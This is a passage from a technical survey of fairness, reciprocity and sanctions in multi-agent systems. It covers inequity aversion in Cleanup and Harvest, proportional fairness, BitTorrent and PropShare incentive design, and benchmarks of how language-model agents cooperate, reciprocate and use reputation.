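where r_i(t) is the agent's reward at step t, and γ and λ are numbers that together set how fast old rewards fade. If their product is 0.9, an apple worth 1 adds 1 to the total when the agent eats it, 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 after ten steps. At each step, the agent receives its own reward minus the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties, calculated from these totals. Every agent can see everyone's total.

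Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with reinforcement learning in two video-game-like worlds, which have since become standard tests:

- **Cleanup** is a public goods problem. Apples grow in a field, but waste collects in a river elsewhere on the map and slows their growth. Each game starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow. Cleaning it earns nothing and takes an agent away from the field.
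- **Harvest** is a common-pool resource. The chance that an apple grows back in a given step is 0.5% with one other apple nearby, 2% with two and 5% with three or more. With none nearby it is zero, so a patch that agents strip bare never recovers.

In both games an apple is worth 1, and an agent can give up 1 to fine another agent 50. Ordinary self-interested learners failed in both. The two kinds of aversion helped in different games.

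| Preference | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Averse to having more | Two of the five agents cleaned regularly, and the group collected many apples | Small improvement when all five agents had it |
| Averse to having less | No improvement | Large improvement even with one such agent, but heavy losses to fines |

An agent that is ahead in Cleanup can reduce its lead by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others. Agents learn this quickly by trial and error. In Harvest, leaving an apple on the tree has only a small and erratic effect on who is ahead, but an agent that minds having less has a reason to fine whoever is taking the most, which discourages overharvesting as it happens.

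When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared in both games. They conclude that inequity aversion works as an early warning. The damage from overharvesting or neglecting the river appears much later, so learners have difficulty connecting it with their actions, whereas a gap in rewards appears immediately.

Two results point to weaknesses. Agents averse to having more were easy to exploit and had to make up most of the group for the approach to work, much as the payoffs in the public goods game would suggest. In a side experiment with two agents in separate rooms, agents averse to having less pressed a button that destroyed the richer agent's remaining apples, although they gained nothing by it. The levelling-down objection to strict equality is that it can favour this kind of outcome.

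Later tests have been less favourable. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in Harvest. The inequity-averse pair earned 0.43 points per step, less than the 0.49 of a purely selfish pair, but each method was trained only once.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) retrained Hughes-style agents with a newer learning algorithm in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. In their seven-agent version of Harvest, the group's final total averaged −1,935, because the agents fined one another or almost stopped harvesting. In Cleanup, a strong penalty on being ahead made agents stop eating altogether. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner.

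The original success therefore depended a good deal on the learner and the weights. Hughes and colleagues had tried many weights and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

### When the agents differ

All of these agents earned the same reward for the same behaviour, so a gap in reward usually meant that an agent was taking too much or doing too little. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents earn different rewards for the same behaviour.

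They start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In their version, the second prisoner has an earlier conviction, which adds five years to every possible sentence. The dilemma remains because each prisoner still saves a year by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. The values in the last two columns below are calculated using the Fehr–Schmidt function with α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, counting each year in prison as −1.

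| First prisoner | Second prisoner | Years in prison | First's utility | Second's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 and 6 | −2.5 | −9.0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 3 and 5 | −3.6 | −6.2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 and 8 | −2.4 | −12.8 |
| Defects | Defects | 2 and 7 | −3.5 | −10.0 |

When the second prisoner betrays a cooperating partner, it still gets the longer sentence, so it is the disadvantaged one under the formula. Inequity aversion is meant to support cooperation, but here it raises the second prisoner's gain from defecting against a cooperator from 1 to 2.8, because defecting also narrows the gap between the two sentences from five years to two.

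Demir and colleagues make three changes. The most important is to rescale each agent's reward by its own range before comparing:

rescaled reward = (reward − agent's lowest) / (agent's highest − agent's lowest).

For both prisoners, being betrayed now counts as 0, mutual defection as 0.33, mutual cooperation as 0.67 and betraying a cooperator as 1. Two prisoners who cooperate therefore no longer have unequal scores, and either prisoner scores higher than the other by betraying it when it cooperates. In longer games, the method rescales the fading totals in the same way, using the lowest and highest values the agent has had so far.

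The second change multiplies an agent's α and β by a number that reflects its influence, so that agents whose actions affect others more have a stronger social preference. Demir and colleagues set these multipliers beforehand, but did not always follow this idea. In one test, the agent with more power over the environment got a smaller multiplier (8) than the ordinary agent (13.5).

The third change removes the need to see everyone's reward. Each agent keeps an estimate of how every other agent is doing and updates it when that agent comes into view. For agents out of sight, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see. The method still relies on agents reporting their own rewards truthfully.

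#### The tests

Demir and colleagues applied the changes both to inequity aversion and to social value orientation, an idea from social psychology that describes how someone weighs their own outcomes against other people's. In the version they used, an angle expresses the balance:

θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward).

At an angle of 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° it gets nothing. The agent loses reward in proportion to the distance between the actual angle and a target, here 45°. If it has 10 and the others average 5, the angle is about 27°, or 18° off target. Negative rewards make the angle ambiguous, since an agent with 5 among others with −5 has the same angle as an agent with −5 among others with 5. Rescaling also removes this problem.

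In the game Coins, two agents collect coins in two colours, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour harms that agent. In the unequal version, one agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. The high earner lost 3 when the other agent took a coin of its colour, and the low earner lost 1. If both agents grab every coin they see, their gains and losses cancel out and both average zero, as selfish learners did. Ordinary inequity aversion reduced the taking somewhat, though the high earner in particular kept taking the other's coins. With the three changes, both agents learned faster to collect only their own colour.

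The clearest evidence for the objection comes from a ten-agent version of Harvest in which half the agents earned three times as much per apple as the others. In this version, agents can fire a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps. Low earners with ordinary inequity aversion lost so much utility from being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Under social value orientation, low earners aimed the beam mainly at high earners, since this narrowed the gap. In both cases, agents had learned to respond this way to a difference that nobody's behaviour had caused. The modified preferences removed this pattern and led to more sustainable harvesting than the originals.

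The three changes also helped when agents earned the same but had different powers, such as a wider beam. But Demir and colleagues only tested the changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Rescaling also makes the moral assumption that every lasting difference in what agents can earn is harmless. An agent that has never earned more than 2 counts as fully satisfied at 2, even if the others regularly earn 10. This suits a robot that can do less because it has a small battery. It would be a poor approach if the low earnings came from an unfair sharing rule, because the agents would then have no reason to object to that rule.

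### Proportional fairness is not proportional reward

Some designs do away with comparisons between agents and build fairness into a single objective. The best known, proportional fairness, comes from telecommunications. An allocation is proportionally fair if switching to any other would bring percentage gains and losses in utility that add up to zero or less. This is the allocation that maximises

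log u_1 + log u_2 + … + log u_n,

which is equivalent to maximising the product of the utilities, known as Nash welfare.

Despite its name, proportional fairness does not mean rewarding agents in proportion to their contributions. In the example of agents that contributed 6, 3 and 1 to a pot of 20, proportional reward gives them 12, 6 and 2. Moving one unit from the first agent to the third would reduce the first agent's share by about 8% and increase the third's by 50%, so this split is not proportionally fair. If utility is the amount received, the proportionally fair split is equal division, with 6.67 each.

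The two differ when agents get different amounts of utility from the same resource. Suppose agent A gets 3 points of utility from each unit of computing, agent B gets 1, and they have 10 units to share.

| Objective | Units for A and B | Utility of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 10 and 0 | 30 and 0 |
| Equal utility | 2.5 and 7.5 | 7.5 and 7.5 |
| Proportional fairness | 5 and 5 | 15 and 5 |

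Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, turned this into a training objective. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected reward plus a fraction a, the altruism level, of the sum of everyone else's logarithms. For two-player dilemmas they calculate how much altruism makes mutual cooperation stable:

a ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S),

where T is the reward for exploiting a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation and S the reward for being exploited. With rewards of 5, 4 and 1, a must be at least 0.16.

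They then trained seven agents in Cleanup. With a = 1, the group collected about 120 apples per game and shared them fairly evenly. A group trained to maximise total reward collected only about 40, nearly all of which went to two agents, and its Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

A group perfectly trained for the largest total would have collected at least as many apples, so this group's lower total reflects a failure of learning. Each of its agents received reward whenever any agent ate, which added the kind of noise to its learning signal that difference rewards reduce. The logarithm weakens this noise because it divides each agent's gain by what that agent already expects to earn.

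Of the levels Xu and colleagues tried, a = 0.7 gave the most apples, while a = 1 gave the fewest apples and the least equal shares, which is consistent with this explanation. The games lasted only 100 steps and apples were plentiful for seven agents, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method works when apples are scarce.

De Jong and Tuyls had already raised a more basic difficulty, that objectives of this kind work only if every agent agrees to maximise them. A central arbitrator can get around this. In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) leave the agents selfish and do not retrain them. The agents report how much they value each available action, and the arbitrator adds to each value an estimate of the action's effect on fairness before it assigns the actions.

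In one test, four agents share a single job that lasts 100 steps. The job pays 1 per step, but handing it over takes a step that pays nothing. If one agent keeps the job, it earns 100 and the others earn nothing. Constant turn-taking earns 50 in total. The best equal solution gives each agent 24, or 96 in total.

The sum of logarithms alone would never lead an agent to hand over the job, because the sum rises even when the richest agent earns another point. The arbitrator therefore also considers how much fairness would improve if another agent took the job. One more point adds 0.05 to the sum for an agent with 20 points, but 0.18 for an agent with 5. With this correction and suitable settings, the arbitrator came close to the best solution. However, the agents must report honestly, since one that overstated how much it valued the job could keep it for longer.

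### Combining altruism with a taste for equality

Wei and colleagues argue that a dislike of inequality is not enough by itself, because it gives agents no reason to want the group to do well. For two agents, their utility function is

u = (w × own^ρ + (1 − w) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where "own" and "other's" are the rewards each agent can expect from now on. The weight w measures selfishness. If ρ is 1, the function is a plain weighted average, and lower values penalise imbalance more.

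They tested it in a difficult two-agent version of Cleanup, in which cleaning failed half the time. "Equality" in the table is 1 when both agents earn the same and 0 when one earns everything. "Shared work" is the same measure applied to cleaning.

| Agents | Reward per step | Equality | Shared work | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Maximising the group's total | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
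| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

Inequity aversion made rewards more equal but hardly raised them. Wei and colleagues observed that free riders mostly narrowed the gap by leaving some apples for the other agent, not by cleaning more. In Harvest, pairs with the combined preference earned 0.72 per step, well above what the selfish or inequity-averse pairs earned.

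Fairness may explain only part of this. In separate tests in Cleanup, stronger altruism increased cleaning, while a stronger preference for equality spread rewards and work more evenly without changing total cleaning. The chosen settings also made agents very generous. With w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, an agent free to divide 20 points would keep only about 5. Two such agents do well together, but a selfish partner could exploit either.

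### Preferences that need no sight of others' rewards

Nearly all these designs require agents to know what others earn, which separately owned agents may have no reason to reveal. Mohamed and colleagues have each agent estimate it instead. The agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same method to predict others' rewards from what it sees them do. If it has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1, it assumes that another agent eating an apple also receives 1. They call the resulting preferences self-referenced.

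One version also adds the future reward the agent would expect in the other's position, to avoid treating a cleaner as a loser. In Cleanup with five agents, inequity aversion based on these estimates worked better than inequity aversion based on the true rewards and more than doubled the poorest agent's earnings. Each agent got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

The most productive agents in the same experiment observed the true rewards and favored higher earnings for others, regardless of equality. They collected 1,530 apples, about 180 more than the self-referenced group, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Equality thus reduced output by about 12% here.

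The advantage did not carry over to every setting:

- In Harvest, agents with access to the true rewards produced the most, although nearly all of the extra apples went to one agent.
- When agents could see only part of the Cleanup map, self-referenced inequity aversion collapsed. The estimate of future reward was to blame, since agents judged each other's prospects from a view of unfamiliar surroundings. A benevolent version that used the estimates to adjust how agents learned, and not as part of their reward, kept working.
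- When two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, all five still ate about the same number, so those two earned about twice as much. This happened with true rewards as well as estimates.

### Whether contribution counts

None of these designs rewards contribution itself. Suppose that in Cleanup one agent spends the whole game cleaning, a second sleeps, and a third eats 40 apples. The first two have both earned nothing, so the Fehr–Schmidt function treats them alike. If the third agent dislikes having more than others, it has as much reason to leave apples for the sleeper as for the cleaner. Proportional fairness also gives the two equal weight.

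These designs account for agents' work only indirectly. Wei and colleagues measure who cleans but don't use this measure in training. Demir and colleagues use influence multipliers to require more of powerful agents, without giving them more reward. Mohamed and colleagues come closest to crediting work, because their estimate of future reward includes the apples a cleaner can expect later. But the estimate depends on where an agent is, not on what it has done, so an idle agent in the same spot would get the same credit.

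A designer who wanted contribution to count could replace each payoff in the Fehr–Schmidt function with Adams's ratio of outcome to input. Agents would then dislike unequal returns on their work rather than unequal totals. They would need a measure of everyone's input, with a minimum above zero, because the ratio is undefined for an agent that contributes nothing.

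## How can an agent repay others in proportion to what they gave?

An agent often can't measure everyone's input, but it can keep track of what each partner has given it and respond in kind, which is called direct reciprocity. Under indirect reciprocity, an agent helps those who have helped third parties.

The best-known reciprocal rule is tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport devised for the repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod thought the rule won because it starts by cooperating, is easy to understand, retaliates, and forgives a partner that goes back to cooperating.

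Tit-for-tat, which copies a partner's last move, works well when there are only two moves, but in most exchanges an agent can give more or less. If one partner lends 6 hours of computing time and another lends 1, an agent using tit-for-tat can treat them differently only by setting a minimum that counts as cooperation. If the minimum were 5 hours, no partner would have a reason to lend more than 5, and one that lent 4.9 would count as a cheat. Tit-for-tat also doesn't specify how to divide limited resources among several partners.

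### BitTorrent as an auction

File-sharing programs have had to solve both problems on a large scale. In BitTorrent, users' computers, called peers, download pieces of large files from one another. Nobody can force a peer to upload. Each peer has a few upload slots, typically four, and reassigns them about every ten seconds. It gives one slot to a random neighbour, so that newcomers with nothing to offer can get started, and the others to the neighbours that have recently sent it the most. Every slot gets the same bandwidth.

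Suppose a peer can send 12 units and has received 6, 3 and 1 from three neighbours. If it divides the 12 units equally among four slots, it sends 3 to each of these neighbours and 3 to a fourth chosen at random. The largest giver gets back half of what it gave, and the smallest gets back three times what it gave.

Most researchers described this as tit-for-tat. In 2008, Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, in *BitTorrent is an Auction*, argued that it is really an auction, in which neighbours bid with uploads and the top bidders win equal prizes. Against tit-for-tat, the best strategy is to cooperate every time. In this auction, it is to bid just enough to come last among the winners. Seen this way, the rule has several weak points:

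- BitTyrant, a modified BitTorrent program, searches for the lowest winning bid and spends what it saves on other neighbours.
- BitThief, another modified program, uploads nothing and asks as many peers as possible for their random slot.
- A peer can bid under several names. If the neighbour that gave 6 posed as two neighbours that gave 3 each, it would win two slots and get back 6 units instead of 3.
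- Neighbours can agree to upload almost nothing. They still win the slots unless enough outsiders bid against them.

### Returning bandwidth in proportion

Levin and colleagues replaced the equal prizes with proportional ones in a program called PropShare. It sends neighbour j

B × (what j gave last round) / (what all neighbours gave last round),

where B is the total amount it can send. In the example, the neighbours that gave 6, 3 and 1 get back 7.2, 3.6 and 1.2. Each unit given earns 1.2, so there is no winning threshold to aim for. False names gain nothing, for the same reason that they gain nothing when agents share a pot in proportion to contribution.

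Collusion also becomes harder, because a single outsider can ruin the agreement. If the three neighbours cut their uploads to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, they would still receive 7.2, 3.6 and 1.2. But an outsider that then gave 1 unit would collect 10.9 of the 12.

Levin and colleagues describe PropShare as strategy-proof, meaning that no peer can gain by departing from it, but their analysis supports a slightly weaker claim. They assume that peers care only about download speed and that users decide beforehand how much upload capacity to offer, so a peer loses nothing by uploading within that limit. Even then, PropShare is not always the best response to other PropShare peers. In the example, the largest giver would get back only 0.44 more for a seventh unit, because most of the return on that unit would come at the expense of the six it had already given, while the smallest giver would get back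 0.98 more for a second unit. A large giver can therefore do better by spreading its uploads more widely.

The possible gain is tiny, however. In simulations, a peer that knew every neighbour's capacity and everyone's bids chose uploads that differed from PropShare's by about 30%, but its downloads were well under 1% faster. A real peer would not have this information.

PropShare rewards a peer for what it uploads but doesn't make it reveal all the pieces it has, so a peer can still cheat by hiding some. Neighbours upload to a peer only while it has pieces they need, so it can keep them uploading for longer by revealing its pieces one at a time, starting with the most common. This keeps its neighbours from getting what they need from each other. When every peer did this in a test with BitTorrent, downloads took 12% longer on average.

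PropShare was faster than BitTorrent in 20 of 21 real downloads, though BitTyrant was often faster than PropShare. Levin and colleagues also ran controlled tests on about 110 computers, in which a single peer used either PropShare or BitTorrent while the others all used the same program as each other. The table gives the single peer's average download time.

| Program the single peer used | Everyone else used BitTyrant | Everyone else used PropShare |
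|---|---|---|
| BitTyrant | 86.9 seconds | 109 seconds |
| PropShare | 70.5 seconds | 107 seconds |

The single peer did better with PropShare than with BitTyrant when the others used BitTyrant, and about equally well with either program when the others used PropShare. But a group using only BitTyrant was faster than a group using only PropShare. BitTyrant peers steadily increase their uploads to one another, which speeds up the whole group but might be open to exploitation.

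### Does everyone get back what they gave?

Wu and Zhang studied proportional response, in which every agent in a network repays its neighbours in proportion to what they gave. They proved that the exchanges settle into a market equilibrium, in which agents in effect buy each other's bandwidth with their own at stable prices. According to *FairTorrent* (Sherman, Nieh and Stein, 2009), this result also implies that repayment becomes fair quickly, after a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the number of peers.

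For example, suppose peer A can send 4 units per round, and B and C can send 3 each. In the first round each peer splits its uploads equally, and after that each repays the others in proportion to what they gave.

| Round | A receives | B and C each receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 3.43 | 3.29 |
| 3 | 3.65 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 3.78 | 3.11 |
| In the long run | 4 | 3 |

Peer B gets more from peer A than from peer C, so B shifts its uploads towards A, and C does the same. In the end every peer receives exactly what it gives, although no peer compares the total it gives with the total it receives.

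A peer cannot always get back as much as it gives. If A could send 10 units and B and C had only 3 each, A could never receive more than 6. In the long run, B and C would each get 5 units for their 3. In a market equilibrium, bandwidth trades for less when it is plentiful, so a very generous peer can get a poor return.

### Repaying debts instead of matching rates

Sherman and colleagues object that proportional response assumes each peer knows how fast every neighbour is currently uploading to it. Measuring this takes time, and by then the neighbour may have slowed down or stopped. PropShare averages its measurements over the last four rounds, and it spends a fifth of its bandwidth trying out new neighbours, which keeps disrupting convergence.

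Their own program, FairTorrent, instead tracks a deficit for each neighbour, which is the amount sent minus the amount received. It sends the next block of data to the neighbour with the lowest deficit, which is the one it owes most.

FairTorrent repays differently from PropShare. If three peers had given 6, 3 and 1 units and FairTorrent had 12 to return, it would first repay those amounts, then spread the other 2 as evenly as possible. With only 5 units, it would return 4, 1 and 0, which is the constrained equal losses rule from the earlier server example. PropShare would return 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and soon stop counting the rest. FairTorrent would carry forward the remaining debts of 2, 2 and 1 and repay them later.

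In the networks that Sherman and colleagues analysed, a FairTorrent peer never gives much more than it gets back, and the maximum excess grows only with the logarithm of the number of peers. In their tests, a fast uploader surrounded by low contributors finished up to five times faster with FairTorrent than with other programs. In real downloads, FairTorrent performed 60–100% better on average. Sherman and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons favoured PropShare and BitTyrant because those programs were allowed about ten times as many connections as the standard program they were tested against.

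FairTorrent has to start every new neighbour at a deficit of zero, so a free rider that has taken more than it gave could return under a new name and get a little more data.

### When no single action counts as cooperating

Bandwidth is easy to count, but help in Cleanup and Harvest is harder to measure because agents give it by cleaning or by holding back, and the benefit comes later. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reciprocate in such settings without telling them which actions were helpful.

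They used two kinds of agent. An innovator learns only from its own reward. An imitator also tries to be as helpful as the innovator, in four steps:

1. It learns to predict its own future reward from the innovator's situation, both with and without knowing the innovator's next action.
2. The difference between the two predictions is the action's "niceness". If the imitator expected 10 and an action lowers this to 8, the niceness is −2.
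3. It adds up the niceness of the innovator's actions, giving older ones less weight, and does the same for its own actions.
4. It loses reward in proportion to the square of the difference between the two totals.

If the innovator's total is −2 and the imitator's is 0, the squared difference is 4, and the imitator can reduce it by becoming less helpful. If the innovator becomes more helpful, the imitator has a reason to become more helpful too. A selfish innovator can thus learn that its behaviour affects how the imitator treats it.

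In five-agent games, groups of one innovator and four imitators earned far more than groups of purely selfish learners. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. When Eccles and colleagues grouped copies of the trained innovator without imitators and let them keep learning, the copies soon cleaned less. Training agents only to copy the innovator's actions did not help, so the benefit came from matching helpfulness.

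In Coins, agents that matched their partner's degree of cooperation earned more than selfish agents but didn't reach full cooperation. An earlier method did, by training one cooperative and one selfish policy in advance and switching between them, which gives the partner a much clearer signal than matching by degree. That method is difficult to use in Cleanup, where a good group needs some agents to clean while others eat.

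The method also assumes that both agents have the same abilities and rewards, because the imitator judges its own actions with a model trained on the innovator's actions, so it would not suit a team of different kinds of robots. It also matches the absolute amount of help, regardless of how much each agent is able to give.

### How far do language models reciprocate?

A designer could write a graded reciprocity rule into a language model's instructions. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) proposes averaging a partner's cooperation over the last few rounds and adjusting the agent's own cooperation in response, within set limits. Most tests measure what models do without a reciprocity rule. These tests mainly use yes-or-no moves, so they show whether models respond to a partner, but not whether models repay in proportion.

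*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models and 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the cooperation games after each kind of move by the other player.

| Model | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
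|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first three seem to reciprocate, though they rarely forgive a defection. The two small GPT-5 models defected almost regardless of what the other player did, and Llama cooperated slightly more with players that had just defected than with those that had just cooperated.

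Successive models from one company could differ as much as models from rival companies. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Over a similar period, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Upgrading an agent to a newer model could therefore greatly change how much it cooperates.

Affonso also found that Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small Haiku models about 40%. This gap is harder to interpret because the larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial per combination, while the small ones also played against other models.

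Models that otherwise look alike behave differently in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Only cooperation like Claude's, which doesn't depend on the threat of retaliation, would carry over to a one-off deal.

#### Habit or response?

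Conditional rates like these can exaggerate reciprocity. A model that always repeats its first move will seem to reciprocate against a tit-for-tat partner, because the partner copies the model's previous move. The partner will soon be cooperating if the model opened by cooperating, and defecting if it opened by defecting.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separated the effect of a partner's cooperation from the effect of the model's own. Five models each played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against themselves, making 200,000 decisions in all. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model cooperated after its partner had cooperated, and after it had cooperated itself. Pure tit-for-tat would score 100 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

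| Model | Effect of partner's last move | Effect of own last move |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17 | 57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19 | 69 |
| Qwen3 235B | −10 | 75 |

Every model's choices depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, though only slightly more for Claude. This may be partly because Han and colleagues told half the players that they were cooperative and half that they were selfish, and a player that sticks to its assigned character will tend to repeat its moves. Pooling the two groups would then make the effect of a model's own last move look larger.

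Factors other than reciprocity also shaped the choices. Multiplying all the penalties by the same number leaves the strategic problem unchanged, yet Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across ten such versions. A designer should be wary of relying on a rate measured with a single set of payoffs.

#### Partners that take advantage

An extortionate player cooperates just often enough that its partner gains by cooperating, but keeps most of the gains for itself. A generous player accepts the smaller share. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) had five small open models play against both types in 30-round prisoner's dilemmas.

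Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The gap was 33 points for a small DeepSeek reasoning model and 2 for another reasoning model, Olmo. Two ordinary chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, cooperated at nearly the same rate with both types of partner. Llama cooperated 28 points more after a partner had betrayed it than after mutual cooperation.

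Retaliation protected the reasoning models, but against extortionate partners it tended to end in mutual defection, which gave each side about 1 point per round instead of the 3 that mutual cooperation gives. Reminding Qwen that the best move now may not give the highest total widened its gap from 53 to 80 points, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. The same reminder did not help Llama.

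### Repaying through reputation

Direct reciprocity fails when agents rarely meet twice. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with a donation game. A donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The two never meet again, and in the next round each switches roles and plays with a new partner.

Donating can still benefit the donor if other agents learn who has refused to donate. Suppose agents donate only to those that have never refused. A donor that gives loses c now and receives b one round later, when it is a recipient. If it values a payoff one round away at a fraction γ of a payoff now, giving is worthwhile when γb ≥ c. If b is four times c, γ must be at least one quarter. But universal refusal is also stable, so the theory does not predict which outcome agents will reach.

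Zhu and colleagues let recipients publish a message about each donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often eight models donated.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
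| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The improvement is large, but the lower figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 points over five runs. Zhu and colleagues treated the game as endless, although the scores correspond to only eight rounds. When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, as theory predicts for selfish players. Some chat models kept donating.

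Gossip also helped agents deal with cheats. They donated less and less to an agent that never gave, which punishes it without the expense of a fine. When two agents refused to donate, praised each other and lied about the rest, agents based on most of the models still earned more than the liars. These agents compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted reports that contradicted it.

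Other tests suggest that models use reputations unevenly. Jung and colleagues found that in one-round games, reasoning models cooperated 53 points more with high-reputation strangers than with low-reputation ones, while the gap for chat models was 37 points. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history, so an agent that had just cooperated could get more cooperation by switching to a new account.

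Cooperation also depended on the wording of the gossip. It dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 without saying which was good. Even after learning what the digits meant, several models still did worse than with full messages. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) addresses a harder version of this problem, in which untrained agents exchange a single number with no agreed meaning and must learn to use it from their payoffs alone.

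## When does punishing cheats help?

Refusing to help a partner that never gives is already a punishment. Many systems go further and impose losses on cheats, meaning agents that break a known rule or contribute less than a set minimum.

### The deterrence condition

A self-interested agent follows a rule if cheating does not pay on average. If p is the chance that others catch a cheat, L the loss they impose and g the gain from cheating, punishment deters when

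p × L > g.

In a public goods game where four players have 20 tokens each and every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, an agent that keeps all its tokens ends up with 20 × 0.6 = 12 more than if it had contributed them all. To deter it, the penalty must be above 12 if the others always notice, or above 24 if they notice half the time.

Observers also make mistakes. If they punish an innocent agent with probability q, following the rule has an expected cost too, and the condition becomes

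(p − q) × L > g.

If cheating agents are punished with probability p = 0.5 and complying agents with probability q = 0.1, the loss from punishment must be above 30 to deter cheating. If q is as large as p, no punishment deters cheating, because an agent is as likely to be punished when it complies as when it cheats.

The agent must also be able to foresee the loss. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many AI agents maintain together, notes that some agents keep no memory between sessions. A ban cannot deter such an agent, though it still limits the damage. The protocol therefore uses sanctions partly to contain damage, and it lets agents and their operators look up the rules and their current standing.

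### Kinds of sanction and their size

Withholding help is the simplest sanction. The punisher usually keeps the resources it would have spent on helping, although rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game leaves both players with nothing. Withholding help works only on agents that need it. Any agent with something to lose can be fined instead, but someone must have the power to collect the fine.

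Excluding a cheat protects the group immediately, but the group loses whatever that agent would have contributed later. This is a reason to keep exclusions short, as the learned planner in the common-pool experiments did. Lowering a cheat's reputation requires very little of the agent that reports it, but this punishment is only as reliable as the reports, and a cheat that can open a new account escapes it.

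*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists penalties that suit software agents. A system can lower an agent's reward during training, block its communication channels, take away its tools or make it less likely to win valuable transactions.

The size of a sanction affects both whether agents cheat and how much. Suppose the rule in the game above is to contribute all 20 tokens, and every breach brings a fine of 5. An agent that holds back one token gains 0.6 and loses 5. One that holds back all 20 gains 12 and also loses 5, so the fine deters small breaches but leaves the largest one profitable. A flat fine of 13 would deter both, but an agent that fell one token short by accident would be fined as much as one that gave nothing. A fine of 0.7 per missing token makes every breach unprofitable and fines the agent that fell one token short only 0.7.

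Sanctions can also become harsher with repeated offences. Elinor Ostrom found that communities that manage shared resources well tend to start with mild penalties. *Deliberative Curation* follows her approach, moving from warnings to rate limits, suspended privileges and finally bans. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives each agent in a simulated market a status (clear, under review, penalised or rehabilitated) and tells it how to recover. Starting with mild penalties limits the consequences of a mistake, but a cheat that can return under a new name can keep receiving the penalty for a first offence.

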